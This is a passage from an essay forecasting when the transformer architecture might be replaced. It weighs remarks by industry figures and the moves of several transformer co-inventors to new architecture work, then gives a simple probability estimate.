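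As Marcus points out, Altman did not claim to have found the new architecture. Altman also gave no date. His bet is therefore mostly that a better design exists, which remains quite likely despite the failed search, and it is very weak evidence about when such a design will become dominant. His suggestion that AI can help with the search could change a forecast, because it implies a higher arrival rate. Dubach makes the same argument at more length and expects the next change to come faster than any earlier one, but can't say whether the transformer will stay dominant for two years or five. For it to be replaced in two years, a successor would already have to be well advanced without anyone outside having recognized it.

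Researchers' career moves may be better evidence than what they say on stage. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's eight inventors and a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI. Google had paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him and part of his start-up's team back. The Chinese technology article *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (字母榜, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer announced Shazeer would be its head of architecture research. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and used to believe that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, has left OpenAI. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026) describes him and a researcher who left Google as now working on a next-generation architecture.

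A third inventor, Llion Jones, works at the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI. He argues that the industry may be stuck on the transformer in *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025), a podcast interview with him and his colleague Luke Darlow. A fourth, Łukasz Kaiser, discusses what might follow the transformer in Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, but doesn't commit to an answer.

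The fact that four of the transformer's eight inventors are looking beyond it is weaker evidence that a change is close than it may seem. People who have changed a field once are unusually likely to want to do it again, and Gomez, whose confidence in 2018 was misplaced, is one of the eight. Those who found companies or research teams to look for a new design also have a professional interest in saying that one is needed. However, a company that has put one of the inventors in charge of architecture can more easily overcome reluctance to pay for a huge training run on an untried design. A trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on transformers because they expected laboratories to have that reluctance.

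These moves justify a modest increase in the arrival rate and a lower share of successors that outsiders will recognize, since much of the work now takes place in companies that may not publish it. Suppose the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the recognized share falls from 80% to 70%. With a three-year lead, the chance of a replacement rises from 6% to 13% within three years and from 23% to 35% within five. The three-year figure more than doubles because both changes make it more likely that a successor is already being built where outsiders can't see it.
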